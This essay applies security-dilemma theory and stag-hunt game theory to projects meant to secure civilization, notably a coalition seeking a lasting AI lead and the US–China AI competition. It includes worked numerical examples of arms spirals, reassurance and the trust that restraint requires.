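# The security dilemma and the offense–defense balance in projects to secure civilization

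## What the security dilemma is, and what it means to secure civilization

In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one party takes to become safer make others less safe, though none of them wants to attack. A country that fears its neighbors enlarges its army. The neighbors cannot be sure of its intentions, so they enlarge their own armies, and the country now faces the larger armies it feared. The parties are usually states, but the reasoning applies to any groups that must protect themselves. Thucydides, writing in the fifth century BCE, traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, treat his history as an early account of the dilemma.

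Advanced AI may soon change what states can do to one another, and it may also give someone the means to protect humanity from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI itself. A project with that aim would need power to work, and that power could set off a security dilemma because others would have reason to fear it.

### Herz and Butterfield

John Herz, a German-born scholar who had emigrated to the United States, named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). His argument starts from a situation in which groups live alongside and deal with each other, with no authority above them that can protect them and enforce their agreements. It does not rely on claims about character. Theorists call this condition anarchy, but they do not mean disorder, since states under anarchy can trade, sign treaties and keep the peace for decades. Herz thought that most periods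 of known history had contained an anarchic society at some level.

A group in this position has to worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it gathers power of its own to escape theirs. That makes the others less secure, and they "prepare for the worst". Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, this process has no natural stopping point, and Herz called it a "vicious circle". It can happen even if every group is a security seeker, one that would leave others alone if it were sure of its own safety.

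Individuals inside a state mostly escape the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a householder can bar the windows or avoid dark streets, which inconveniences only criminals. States have fewer such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade.

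The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar conclusion by a different route, first in a lecture published in 1950 as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* and then in his book *History and Human Relations* (1951). He observed that in wartime each side sees only the enemy's sins, while historians writing long afterwards tend to find that both sides were half right, one perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, and that a "terrible predicament" had put them at cross-purposes. Each government knows that it means no harm but forgets that the other cannot see its intentions from the inside. So when the other side arms, the first can find no innocent explanation and concludes that it is dealing with an aggressor. Butterfield called this condition "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a common ruler live in dread of one another.

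An exchange Jervis quotes from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty shows the mistake. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said that any nation that felt threatened should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Neither man considered that the Soviet government might fear an attack without planning one.

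According to Booth and Wheeler, Herz thought fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield thought the fear itself came from people's inability to grasp how their own peaceful motives could look threatening. On Herz's account, even very imaginative statesmen would have reason to arm, since they might understand each other perfectly today and still, as Jervis notes, be unable to bind their successors. Butterfield held the tragedy to be a necessary consequence of "man's universal sin", according to QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026).

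Herz was more hopeful than Butterfield, even though he emphasized anarchy, which is harder to abolish than the failure of imagination Butterfield emphasized is to correct. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would overcome mutual suspicion. Herz believed that two adversaries could come to see each other's hostility as a defensive response to their own acts, though he later lost faith that the United States would act on that insight after the Cold War. The disagreement matters to anyone who builds something powerful and calls it protective. If Herz was right, they can reduce others' fear by learning how they look from outside and adjusting what they do. But if Butterfield was right, sincere assurances will do very little, and presumably only limits that others can check would help.

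Both accounts are limited in scope. A contemporary reviewer of Butterfield's book, in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week*, complained that Butterfield carried Christian charity "almost to excess", because the power of bad men is never negligible. The complaint has some merit. The security dilemma explains how states that seek security end up fighting, but not why a greedy state, one that would expand even if it were secure, acts as it does. Nor does the theory imply that greedy states are rare.

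### Two states, three rounds

Suppose two states, A and B, share a border and have 100 army units each. Neither wants the other's land, and so far neither has paid much attention to the size of the other's army. Once alarmed, though, each tries to keep about a tenth more units than its neighbor in case its count is wrong, a rule its generals consider prudent.

In the first round, bandits raid A's far frontier, and A raises 20 more units to deal with them. B sees 120 units across the border. A explains that the new units are for fighting bandits, but B cannot verify this, and the units could march toward B instead, so B increases its own force to 132 units.

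A's government knows what its own 20 units were for, so B's extra 32 look unprovoked to it. In the second round, A raises its total to 145 units and puts its border garrisons on alert. B takes the alert as a sign of a coming attack, so it alerts its own garrisons and raises its total to 160.

In the third round, A goes to 176 and signs a defense pact with the country on B's far side. B now has to prepare for a possible war on two fronts, so it goes to 194, and its staff starts planning to defeat one enemy quickly before the other can move.

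A now has 76 percent more troops than it started with and B has 94 percent more. The ratio between them has barely changed. Both are now in more danger, because garrisons on alert leave little time to correct a mistake and B has a plan that works only if it moves early. Neither government did anything foolish, given what it knew. Theorists call this sequence a spiral, in which each side's precautions confirm the other's fears and prompt more precautions. The steps in this example are typical. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* also lists arms, alerts and alliances.

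In each round, B has to interpret what A is doing and then choose a response. Booth and Wheeler define the security dilemma by these two decisions, which are easy to confuse. B can create hostility that nobody intended by responding with force when A meant no harm, or expose itself to coercion by trusting A when A did mean harm. Booth and Wheeler use a separate term, the security paradox, for the outcome in which A and B both sought safety but end up less safe.

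In real cases, the fears are often partly correct. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany's navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that their own fleet could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

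According to CESRAN's *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis*, the idea had less influence than it deserved until Jervis took it up in the mid-1970s. He and his successors asked when the dilemma is severe and when it hardly matters. It is worse under offense dominance, when attack takes fewer resources than defense, because each side must then more than match the other's buildup and has a reason to move first. It is also worse when others cannot tell preparations for defense from preparations for attack, as B could not with A's 20 units, and when intentions are uncertain, including those of a friendly government's successors.

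### Existential security

The usual name for the goal of a project to protect humanity is existential security, a term the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord introduced in *The Precipice* (2020). It means a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a permanent worldwide tyranny.

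The hardest part of the definition to meet is that the risk "stays low." Even a risk of one in a thousand per year, if it continues for a thousand years, leaves only about a 37 percent chance of getting through them all. Someone therefore has to maintain the safeguards and keep improving them as technology changes, which requires lasting institutions with lasting powers.

A civilizational security project is any organized attempt to protect humanity as a whole from destruction or irreversible loss, whether one state, a coalition, or a common body runs it. Many of these projects, such as seed vaults, pose no threat to neighboring states, but others can alarm them.

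In one possible project to secure civilization, a coalition of states pools its laboratories and computing power to gain a lasting lead in AI. Its members reason that someone will gain such a lead, that it would be a disaster for everyone if the leader were careless or cruel, and that being stronger than everyone else would let them stop others from building the most dangerous systems. In another, governments set up a common body to monitor dangerous technology so that nobody can prepare a catastrophe in secret. Its inspectors visit data centers and biological laboratories in every member state and report what they find to all the members.

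### Three terms for advanced AI

People who discuss such projects use three expressions that overlap in conversation and mean different things.

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and the distribution of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the term is defined by effects, a large number of modest systems could qualify. Superintelligence is defined by ability, and the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over rivals large enough for its holder to impose its will on all of them and keep doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, uses a very similar definition and stresses that the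 holder must be able to sustain the position indefinitely.

Neither transformative AI nor superintelligence guarantees anyone a decisive advantage. Transformative AI could spread as widely as electricity did, and two rivals could reach superintelligence in the same month. Even a monopoly on a terrible weapon is not always enough. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and could not dictate to the Soviet Union. Patell and Guest doubt that an AI lead would give a state much more power over a nuclear-armed rival, because the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions at once.

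In a security dilemma, though, what a government believes may matter as much as the facts. Patell and Guest argue that a foreign government may consider extreme preventive action if it thinks a rival is about to gain such an advantage and fears for its country's survival, even if the advantage would never have materialized. Outsiders also may not distinguish between a company and its government as insiders do. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

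### Who runs it

The puzzle is that a project meant to protect everyone must be run by someone, and the others must live with its powers.

Jervis described the general form of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. States that are hard to conquer can usually relax, which makes cooperation easier. That benefit disappears when a state is safe because it is more powerful than most others, since it can then exploit them from a secure position and they have little leverage over its behavior. He thought a state should ideally be able to survive being cheated but still lose a lot over time if cooperation broke down. A coalition with a lasting AI lead would easily survive being cheated, but it might well lose little if cooperation broke down.

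The common body is probably gentler. But inspection has limits, which Jervis also spelled out. It relieves immediate worries and gives warning, yet even a perfect system cannot guarantee that a state will not later develop aggressive aims and the means to act on them. Members will therefore want the body to be able to act on what it finds, and once it can, they have to ask who commands the enforcers.

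A project to protect everyone has an unusually large area to defend. The Austrian statesman Metternich, whose reasoning Jervis cites, held that a mistake inside any state may disturb the peace of its neighbors, and that the great powers therefore had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller ones. Applied to engineered viruses instead of revolutions, the same argument supports policing laboratories abroad. The argument is stronger for viruses, which really do cross borders, but the supervised countries have the same grounds for alarm. The area to defend also tends to grow. Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the general staff found a new region that Britain had to hold in order to protect the approaches to India: "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India." Jervis adds that the more a state values its security above all else, the more it reacts to even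 minimal threats. The stakes of extinction are about as high as any, so people who believe they are preventing it may find it hard to accept that any place is outside their concern.

A civilizational project differs from the competition between groups that Herz described in that some of the safety it produces also goes to outsiders, which gives them a reason to welcome it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state outside the coalition faces a 2 percent chance per decade of dying in a global catastrophe, and that the project would cut this to 0.5 percent. If the state considers subjugation equally bad, it gains from the project only if it puts the chance that the coalition will subjugate it below 1.5 percent per decade. If it puts that chance at 5 percent, it is better off resisting, so the two sides can agree completely about the danger to humanity and still end up in a spiral over who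 should control the means of preventing it.

Whether that would happen depends on judgments that build on one another. The first is about motives, because reassurance that calms a frightened rival may embolden a greedy one. If the problem is fear, the assessor has to work out how much trust each side needs before it can safely show restraint. That depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can see that defensive preparations are defensive. Nuclear weapons have to be considered separately, because the major powers can currently destroy each other even after absorbing a first strike, and an AI lead might or might not change this. A shift in power also takes time, and a state that sees its position slipping may be tempted to strike while it still can.

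Some theorists think that neither clever weapons choices nor trust-building can remove the dilemma while anarchy lasts. If they are right, the only remaining option is a world authority. The assessor must then ask whether one would end the dilemma, and how dangerous the years would be while it was forming or failing. Settlements in space would raise the same questions at distances a common authority might not reach. After making these judgments, the assessor can compare particular designs for securing civilization and say which ones the theory supports.

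## How to tell mutual fear from aggression

A government that faces a hostile rival has to work out why the rival is hostile. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that disputes over whether to be firm or conciliatory are usually disagreements about this question, and that the people in them tend to hold one of two models of how conflicts begin.

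In the deterrence model, conflict comes from a state that wants more than it has and is looking for weakness. It first demands something small that is hardly worth a fight. If the defenders give in, it learns that demands work and makes a larger one, and when they finally refuse, it doesn't believe them. People who reason this way conclude that defenders should refuse early, and they usually have the 1930s in mind.

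In the spiral model, conflict comes from fear, as it did between A and B in the three-round example. Each side sees the other's firmness as preparation for attack, so the remedy is to reassure the other side. People who reason this way tend to think of the outbreak of World War I in 1914.

Threats and concessions both do damage when a government uses them on the wrong kind of rival. Threatening a frightened state confirms its fears, while conceding to a greedy one encourages it to ask for more. Suppose a coalition with a lead in AI lets an outside government inspect its data centers. The inspection would probably calm a frightened government, but a greedy one would learn where the buildings are and how the coalition guards them.

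Jervis thought each model fits some states. Where possible, he preferred policies that work if the government has read its rival correctly and do little harm if it hasn't. Weapons that can defend a border but not cross one are the obvious example, because they discourage a greedy neighbor without alarming a frightened one. Such weapons do not always exist, and without them the government has to judge its rival's motives.

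### Tang's three conditions

Shiping Tang thought that scholars had stretched the term "security dilemma" to cover almost any arms race. In *The Security Dilemma* (2009), he counts a rivalry as one only if the parties live under anarchy, neither sets out to threaten the other's security, and they accumulate power that includes some ability to attack.

Seed vaults and many other civilizational security projects don't meet the third condition, but a coalition with a lasting lead in AI easily does.

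The second condition is harder, partly because it applies to both sides. Someone planning a protective project will ask whether outsiders are aggressive, but may forget to ask the same about the project's own members. If an influential member hopes to use the project's AI to overthrow a foreign government, that government faces a threat, and better explanations of the project's aims will not help. The condition can also lapse, since two states that began as security seekers may come to want each other's ruin after twenty years of arming against each other.

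Motives are often mixed as well. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) uses the word "greedy" because terms like "expansionist" blur two reasons for taking territory, insecurity and greed. A state can have either motive, both or neither, which gives four types. The state with both is the hardest to deal with, since threats make it more afraid and concessions encourage its greed. On a strict reading of Tang, such a state is not in a security dilemma, though fear may still explain much of what it does.

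### Whether fear can cause war without greed

Randall Schweller challenged the idea of the security dilemma itself in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). He reasoned that if every state wanted only to keep what it has, no state would attack and none would have anything to fear. He argued that real states fear one another because some of them are predators, and that these greedy states explain war. As Glaser summarizes him, once a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma, because the others are arming against a real danger.

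The argument is a useful corrective, but it assumes too quickly that if no state is greedy, every state will know this. A government may be unable to tell that its neighbors are harmless even when they all are. A follower of Schweller might answer that honest states can show their honesty, for example by opening their budgets and debates to outsiders, and that a state that hides its plans deserves suspicion. That is sometimes right, but a weak state also has good reason for secrecy, because a stronger one could exploit what it learned.

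John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that even states that want only to survive will behave aggressively, because no state can know how much power is enough. A state might be safe with twice its rival's strength, or it might need three times as much, and the answer could change within twenty years as economies grow at different rates. He concluded that a prudent state gains power whenever the likely losses are acceptable, and that it is safest when it dominates its region. If he is right, trying to tell frightened states from greedy ones is mostly wasted effort, since both expand when they can.

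His premise has some force for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measures of its capabilities are imprecise. A state that cannot measure its rival's strength will find it hard to tell when it has enough of its own. But his conclusion doesn't quite follow, because expansion can set off a spiral that leaves the expanding state less safe. Glaser similarly argues that governments that assume the worst whenever they are unsure adopt overly competitive policies and provoke the hostility they were guarding against.

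Glaser's position lies between these two. He thinks that uncertainty can produce a real security dilemma among sensible governments, but that Jervis never properly explained how. Jervis observed that governments cannot infer motives from weapons and therefore assume the worst. Glaser replies that this is bad logic, because if a weapons purchase carries no information about motives, it should not change the observer's opinion of them.

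A rational government can still become more suspicious of a rival if it assumes the rival feels safe. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is greedy, and then A builds missiles. B believes there is a 90 percent chance that a greedy A would do this. If B thinks a frightened but harmless A would be just as likely to build them, its estimate stays at 20 percent. But if B is so sure of its own innocence that it assumes A feels safe, it might put the chance that a harmless A would build missiles at only 30 percent. B's estimate that A is greedy then rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent.

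B's arithmetic is correct, but B has assumed that A sees B as B sees itself, which is Butterfield's failure of imagination expressed as a probability. Glaser, drawing on work by the game theorist Andrew Kydd, notes that B doesn't have to be certain that the arming state feels secure, because thinking it possible is enough to start a spiral. If B gives that possibility an even chance, its estimate still rises to 27 percent, and the next round starts from there.

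This also repairs a weakness in the spiral model. Jervis had explained that a state that arms gains less safety than it hoped for because its rival arms in reply. But if the rival only matches the buildup, the state should end up roughly as safe as it was before, and Glaser asks why it should end up less safe. One answer is that the buildup convinces the rival that the state is greedier than it had thought.

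### Jervis on the Cold War

Jervis came to doubt that the Cold War was a security dilemma, though many readers treat it as the standard example. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls reading Jervis's article "Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?" three or four times before he accepted that the answer was no. When they met, Gavin asked what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, and whether Jervis believed that such a thing existed, and Jervis replied with questions of his own.

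His reasons had much to do with ideology. The United States and the Soviet Union each hoped the other's social system would give way, so neither was content simply to keep what it had. Tang's second condition therefore fails, or at least looks doubtful. Better communication could not have resolved such a conflict, because part of what each side feared about the other was true.

The Cold War still involved plenty of misunderstanding. Casler and Yarhi-Milo, in an essay published alongside Gavin's, report that Jervis compared world politics to Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which each character sees the same events differently without noticing that the others don't share his view. Jervis thought this helped explain the deep misperceptions Washington and Moscow had about each other. So a rivalry that fails the test as a whole can include episodes, such as a particular weapons program or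 a crisis, in which each side mainly fears the other. An assessor who labels the whole rivalry "greedy" could miss the chance to calm one of these episodes.

The Cold War also exposed a weakness in the deterrence model. Many officials in Washington believed that a defeat in one country would embolden adversaries everywhere, and some used this "domino theory" to justify fighting in Vietnam. Jervis liked to point out a paradox in the theory, which James Davis retells in the same collection. Leaders who believe the theory may act especially boldly after a limited defeat, to show that they are not weak. An adversary that took the defeat as a sign of weakness would then be mistaken because those leaders believed the theory.

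### Reading intentions

Governments work hard to discover each other's motives because so much depends on them. Jervis divided their evidence into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note promising peace. An index is something observers believe a state could not easily fake because it is tied so closely to the state's abilities or aims. Landing craft, for example, are a much stronger index of a state's ability to invade than of its wish to do so.

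Signals are weak evidence of a state's motives unless lying would hurt the sender, as Casler and Yarhi-Milo explain, because a greedy state will promise peace as readily as a frightened one. Indices, such as the weapons a state buys, are better evidence but still ambiguous. According to Glaser, even a state that wants only security may buy offensive weapons, for example to protect distant allies or to retake ground it lost at the start of a war. If it believes its rival is greedy, it may even see a security reason to seize territory first, which would look like greed to an observer.

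In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can almost never be confident that another great power means well. Intentions are ideas in the minds of a few leaders, and outsiders have no direct access to them. Observable evidence, such as a country's form of government, declared goals, arms or past conduct, is nearly always compatible with both good and bad intentions. Rosato's case that certainty is unavailable is hard to rebut, but he may demand too much, since governments regularly act without confidence and have to choose between probabilities.

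In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how British officials judged the intentions of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged those of the Soviet Union. She found that leaders gave great weight to their personal impressions of foreign leaders, especially from meetings, and to vivid events that fitted what they already believed. Intelligence services relied mainly on counts of military forces, which they were organized to measure. Neither group relied consistently on the costly signals that theorists consider most informative.

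Her finding suggests that anyone designing reassurance should ask who in the other government has to be persuaded. A president who trusts his memory of a dinner may not notice an expensive, carefully planned gesture, while his intelligence service keeps counting missiles, or in future perhaps chips.

Two people in the same government can also read the same evidence differently for years. Casler and Yarhi-Milo cite Winston Churchill, who raised the alarm about Germany soon after Hitler took power, and Neville Chamberlain, who came to a similar view only in March 1939. They list biases that Jervis thought would lead leaders into error, including the tendencies to see others' behavior as more planned than it is and to overestimate how often one is its target. Both make leaders more likely to conclude that a rival is hostile. Wishful thinking, also on the list, has the opposite effect, so an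 assessor cannot correct for bias by always adjusting in the same direction.

Future intentions are even harder to judge than present ones, because leaders cannot bind their successors and some future intentions have not yet been formed. Glaser treats this as a separate kind of uncertainty that nothing can remove.

### Two problems that AI makes worse

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them as independent states. They find two obstacles that exist even without AI, but that AI makes larger.

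Patell and Guest describe a power-shift problem, in which a promise that a state makes while others can still hurt it may not bind it once they cannot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would lose trade and goodwill worth 50 if it broke a promise not to coerce its rivals. It would gain only 20 by coercing them today, because they can hit back, so the promise is believable. With a decisive lead, it might gain 500, far more than it would lose. The penalty may also shrink. Patell and Guest observe that if AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look large today could seem trivial later. They add that it is unclear whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the United States gained by it.

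Good conduct now therefore proves less than it seems to, because an aggressive government with the same prospects would also behave well and wait. This is one form of commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

The type-shift problem is that the government may change. Formal theories of signaling usually assume that a state has a fixed character, its "type", which others gradually discover. But governments replace their leaders, and leaders change their minds. If each of five successive elections carries a 10 percent chance of producing a government that would exploit a decisive lead, the chance that at least one will is 41 percent, however sincere the first government was. Patell and Guest add that power may change the people who hold it. No official has ever held the kind of power a decisive lead would give, so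 an adversary has no record of how officials behave with it and may well assume the worst.

Higher penalties for breaking a promise address the power shift, if they can be made high enough, but they do less about a future leader who ignores penalties. To guard against such a leader, the project would need arrangements that stay in place whoever governs.

The obstacles look most severe when the adversary is certain that a decisive lead is coming, but in practice it will have doubts. It might see a 40 percent chance that such a lead is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 30 percent chance that the United States would then use the lead to destroy the adversary. The combined risk would be 6 percent. Reassurance that halved the last probability would lower the combined risk to 3 percent, and Patell and Guest think such a partial improvement may be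 enough to keep an adversary from extreme measures.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The contest between the United States and China over AI fairly clearly meets two of Tang's conditions. No authority above the two countries could enforce a bargain on AI. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that the United States could neither trust China to keep such a bargain nor verify that it did. Advanced AI also plainly includes some ability to attack, at least through cyber operations. The remaining condition concerns the two countries' motives.

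Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. At least in public, China does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in the outcome.

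If Rendall and colleagues are right, one particular competition has not fully begun, but that does not settle whether China is a security seeker, on Taiwan or anywhere else. A frightened state may race because it fears coming second, and a greedy one may stay out of the race because it doesn't believe in superintelligence or prefers other means.

Several observers say China has other priorities. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials are concentrating on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that China is trying to win users abroad with cheap, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though he adds that Beijing is still investing in innovation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*,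 says that Chinese leaders worry less about AI escaping human control than about it helping a mass movement topple the Communist Party.

Open release is probably the best evidence here, because a state that allows it gives something up. A state that expected to rule the world through its AI would have reason to keep its best models at home. Suppose China would be twice as likely to let its companies give their models away if it were not racing as it would be if it were. Someone who started at even odds should then lower the chance that China is racing to one in three, which is a real but modest change.

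Even that may be too generous, since China lacks the chips for a different strategy. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for AI, while the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months. A country in that position might well favor cheap models and wide adoption whatever its long-term goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese approach to both industry constraints and government policy, and the evidence so far does not separate their effects. Chan says that companies such as DeepSeek have so little computing power that they think self-improving AI is a long way off. If so, their view could change when they get more chips.

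Some signs point the other way, though they come from companies rather than the government. According to Mint's *AI race*, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they too can feel the risks that American companies describe. Chinese laboratories have begun to speak openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) surveys Chinese statements from November 2026 and reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

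The newest evidence about the government is mixed. In the same month, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, called this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative outlet. A government would have a reason not to race if it believed this warning. But the article did not call for slowing down, and a government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously also has a new reason to fear that its rival will reach one first.

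Tang's test applies to Washington as well. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington's declared aim is "global AI dominance", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. If an analyst in Beijing judged the United States by the standards American analysts apply to China, he or she could easily conclude that it was greedy. But the analyst would also have to explain why Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, since a state determined to win by any means would be unlikely to do either.

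The closest thing to a security dilemma here is the way each side hears the other's talk of safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, in The New Indian Express, reports that he also said in the same essay that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering". Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University, told the state-run Global Times, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages. The Week quotes Kat Cammack, an American congresswoman, who thinks Beijing would be "perfectly happy" to watch Washington scare America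 into slowing down. Even if Amodei is sincere, the Chinese ministry has grounds for suspicion, because his proposal would leave China behind.

Rendall and colleagues are probably right that Beijing had not begun an all-out race by October 2026. Their evidence is a much weaker guide to what it would do if it had more chips or were more afraid, and they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. An assessor could watch for Chinese companies that stop releasing their best models, or for the state gathering scarce chips into a single secret program. Osaji reports that China's current five-year plan already centralizes control over where data centers are built. He explains this as a way to cut costs, but it would also be a convenient first step toward such a program.

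Until the signs are clearer, Jervis's advice to prefer policies that work even if a state misjudges its rival's motives still applies. Rendall and colleagues suggest one such policy, sharing methods for keeping AI under human control, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. China would not want to lose control of its own AI systems whether it is driven by fear or greed, and neither would the United States. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI obey its owner also makes it more useful to an owner with bad aims, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

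## How to work out how much trust restraint requires

A government that has concluded its rival is probably frightened rather than greedy still has to decide whether to hold back from arming, and a wrong guess could leave it defenseless. How sure it needs to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose, and simple game theory can show how.

Jervis opened his 1978 article with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who set out to trap a stag. They all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but if one runs after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet each will leave his post if he thinks another is about to. He may suspect that a companion can't control himself, or that the companion distrusts a third hunter. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then have reason to doubt him too.

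Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. Mutual restraint is best for everyone, but a side that shows restraint alone gets its worst outcome, so each side's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to show restraint too. Two states, A and B, deciding whether to arm might face the illustrative payoffs below. The table gives only A's payoffs because B's are symmetric.

| | B holds back | B arms |
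|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A arms | 3 | 2 |

If B holds back with probability p, A can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from arming. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so A needs to think B is more than 2/3 likely to hold back.

Two differences in the table give the same answer. If B arms, A loses 2 by having held back. If B holds back, A gains 1 by having done the same. The trust required is the possible loss divided by the loss plus the gain, here 2/(2 + 1).

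In the earlier missile example, B first put the chance that A was greedy at 20 percent. If a greedy A always arms and a harmless A always holds back, B can be 80 percent confident of A's restraint, which is enough for B to hold back too. After B misreads the missiles and raises its estimate to 43 percent, its confidence falls to 57 percent, which is too low, so B arms.

### When trust cannot help

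If arming alone is worth 5 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, each side does better to arm whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither armed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A had proof of B's good intentions, it would learn only that it could arm without opposition. A greedy state often has payoffs like these, but a security seeker can have them too, if it feels safer ahead of its rival than level with it.

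Jervis notes that arming is the only rational choice if the two sides play a prisoner's dilemma once, but that if they play it indefinitely, it can be analyzed much like a stag hunt, because a side that cheats today may lose cooperation later.

The common mistake is to call every race a prisoner's dilemma without checking the payoffs. Jervis found a similar mistake in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a line alone, if Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. He favored building on the basis of these three cases, but never considered the case in which neither country built.

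### How vulnerability changes the answer

Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions and prefers venison.

In the illustrative game, suppose attack is easy, so a state that holds back alone gets −6 instead of 0. Its possible loss is now 8, and the trust required rises to 8/9. If defense is easy and holding back alone still yields 1, the trust required falls to 1/2. The states' motives are the same in both cases. A state that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what the other does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign.

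The American argument over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb was partly about this payoff. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about AI is likewise about how bad it would be if a rival gained a lead.

Making an arms race worse does not always produce mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma above, arming alone is worth 5. If mutual arming were worth −3 instead of 2, A would do best to hold back when it expected B to arm, and to arm when it expected B to hold back. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and each side tries to convince the other that it will arm regardless.

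### Ten parties

A civilizational security project will usually need restraint from more than two parties. Suppose there are ten, their choices are independent, and a single defector ruins restraint for everyone. If each party holds back with probability q, the chance that all nine others hold back is q⁹. For q⁹ to exceed 2/3, q must be above about 95.6 percent.

| Payoff of restraint when another party arms | Trust required, two parties | Reliability required of each of nine others |
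|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 92.6% |
| 0 | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| −6 | 88.9% | 98.7% |

It is not very realistic to assume that the governments choose independently. They read the same news and may rely on the same inspectors, so they will often hold back together or arm together. If each of the nine is 90 percent reliable and their choices are independent, the chance that all hold back is only 39 percent. If every failure would come from one shared cause, such as a false report that reaches all of them, the chance is 90 percent. For a given level of individual reliability, common causes therefore make group restraint more likely. But alarm spreads among governments, as it does among the hunters, and one government's doubts can lower the reliability of all the rest.

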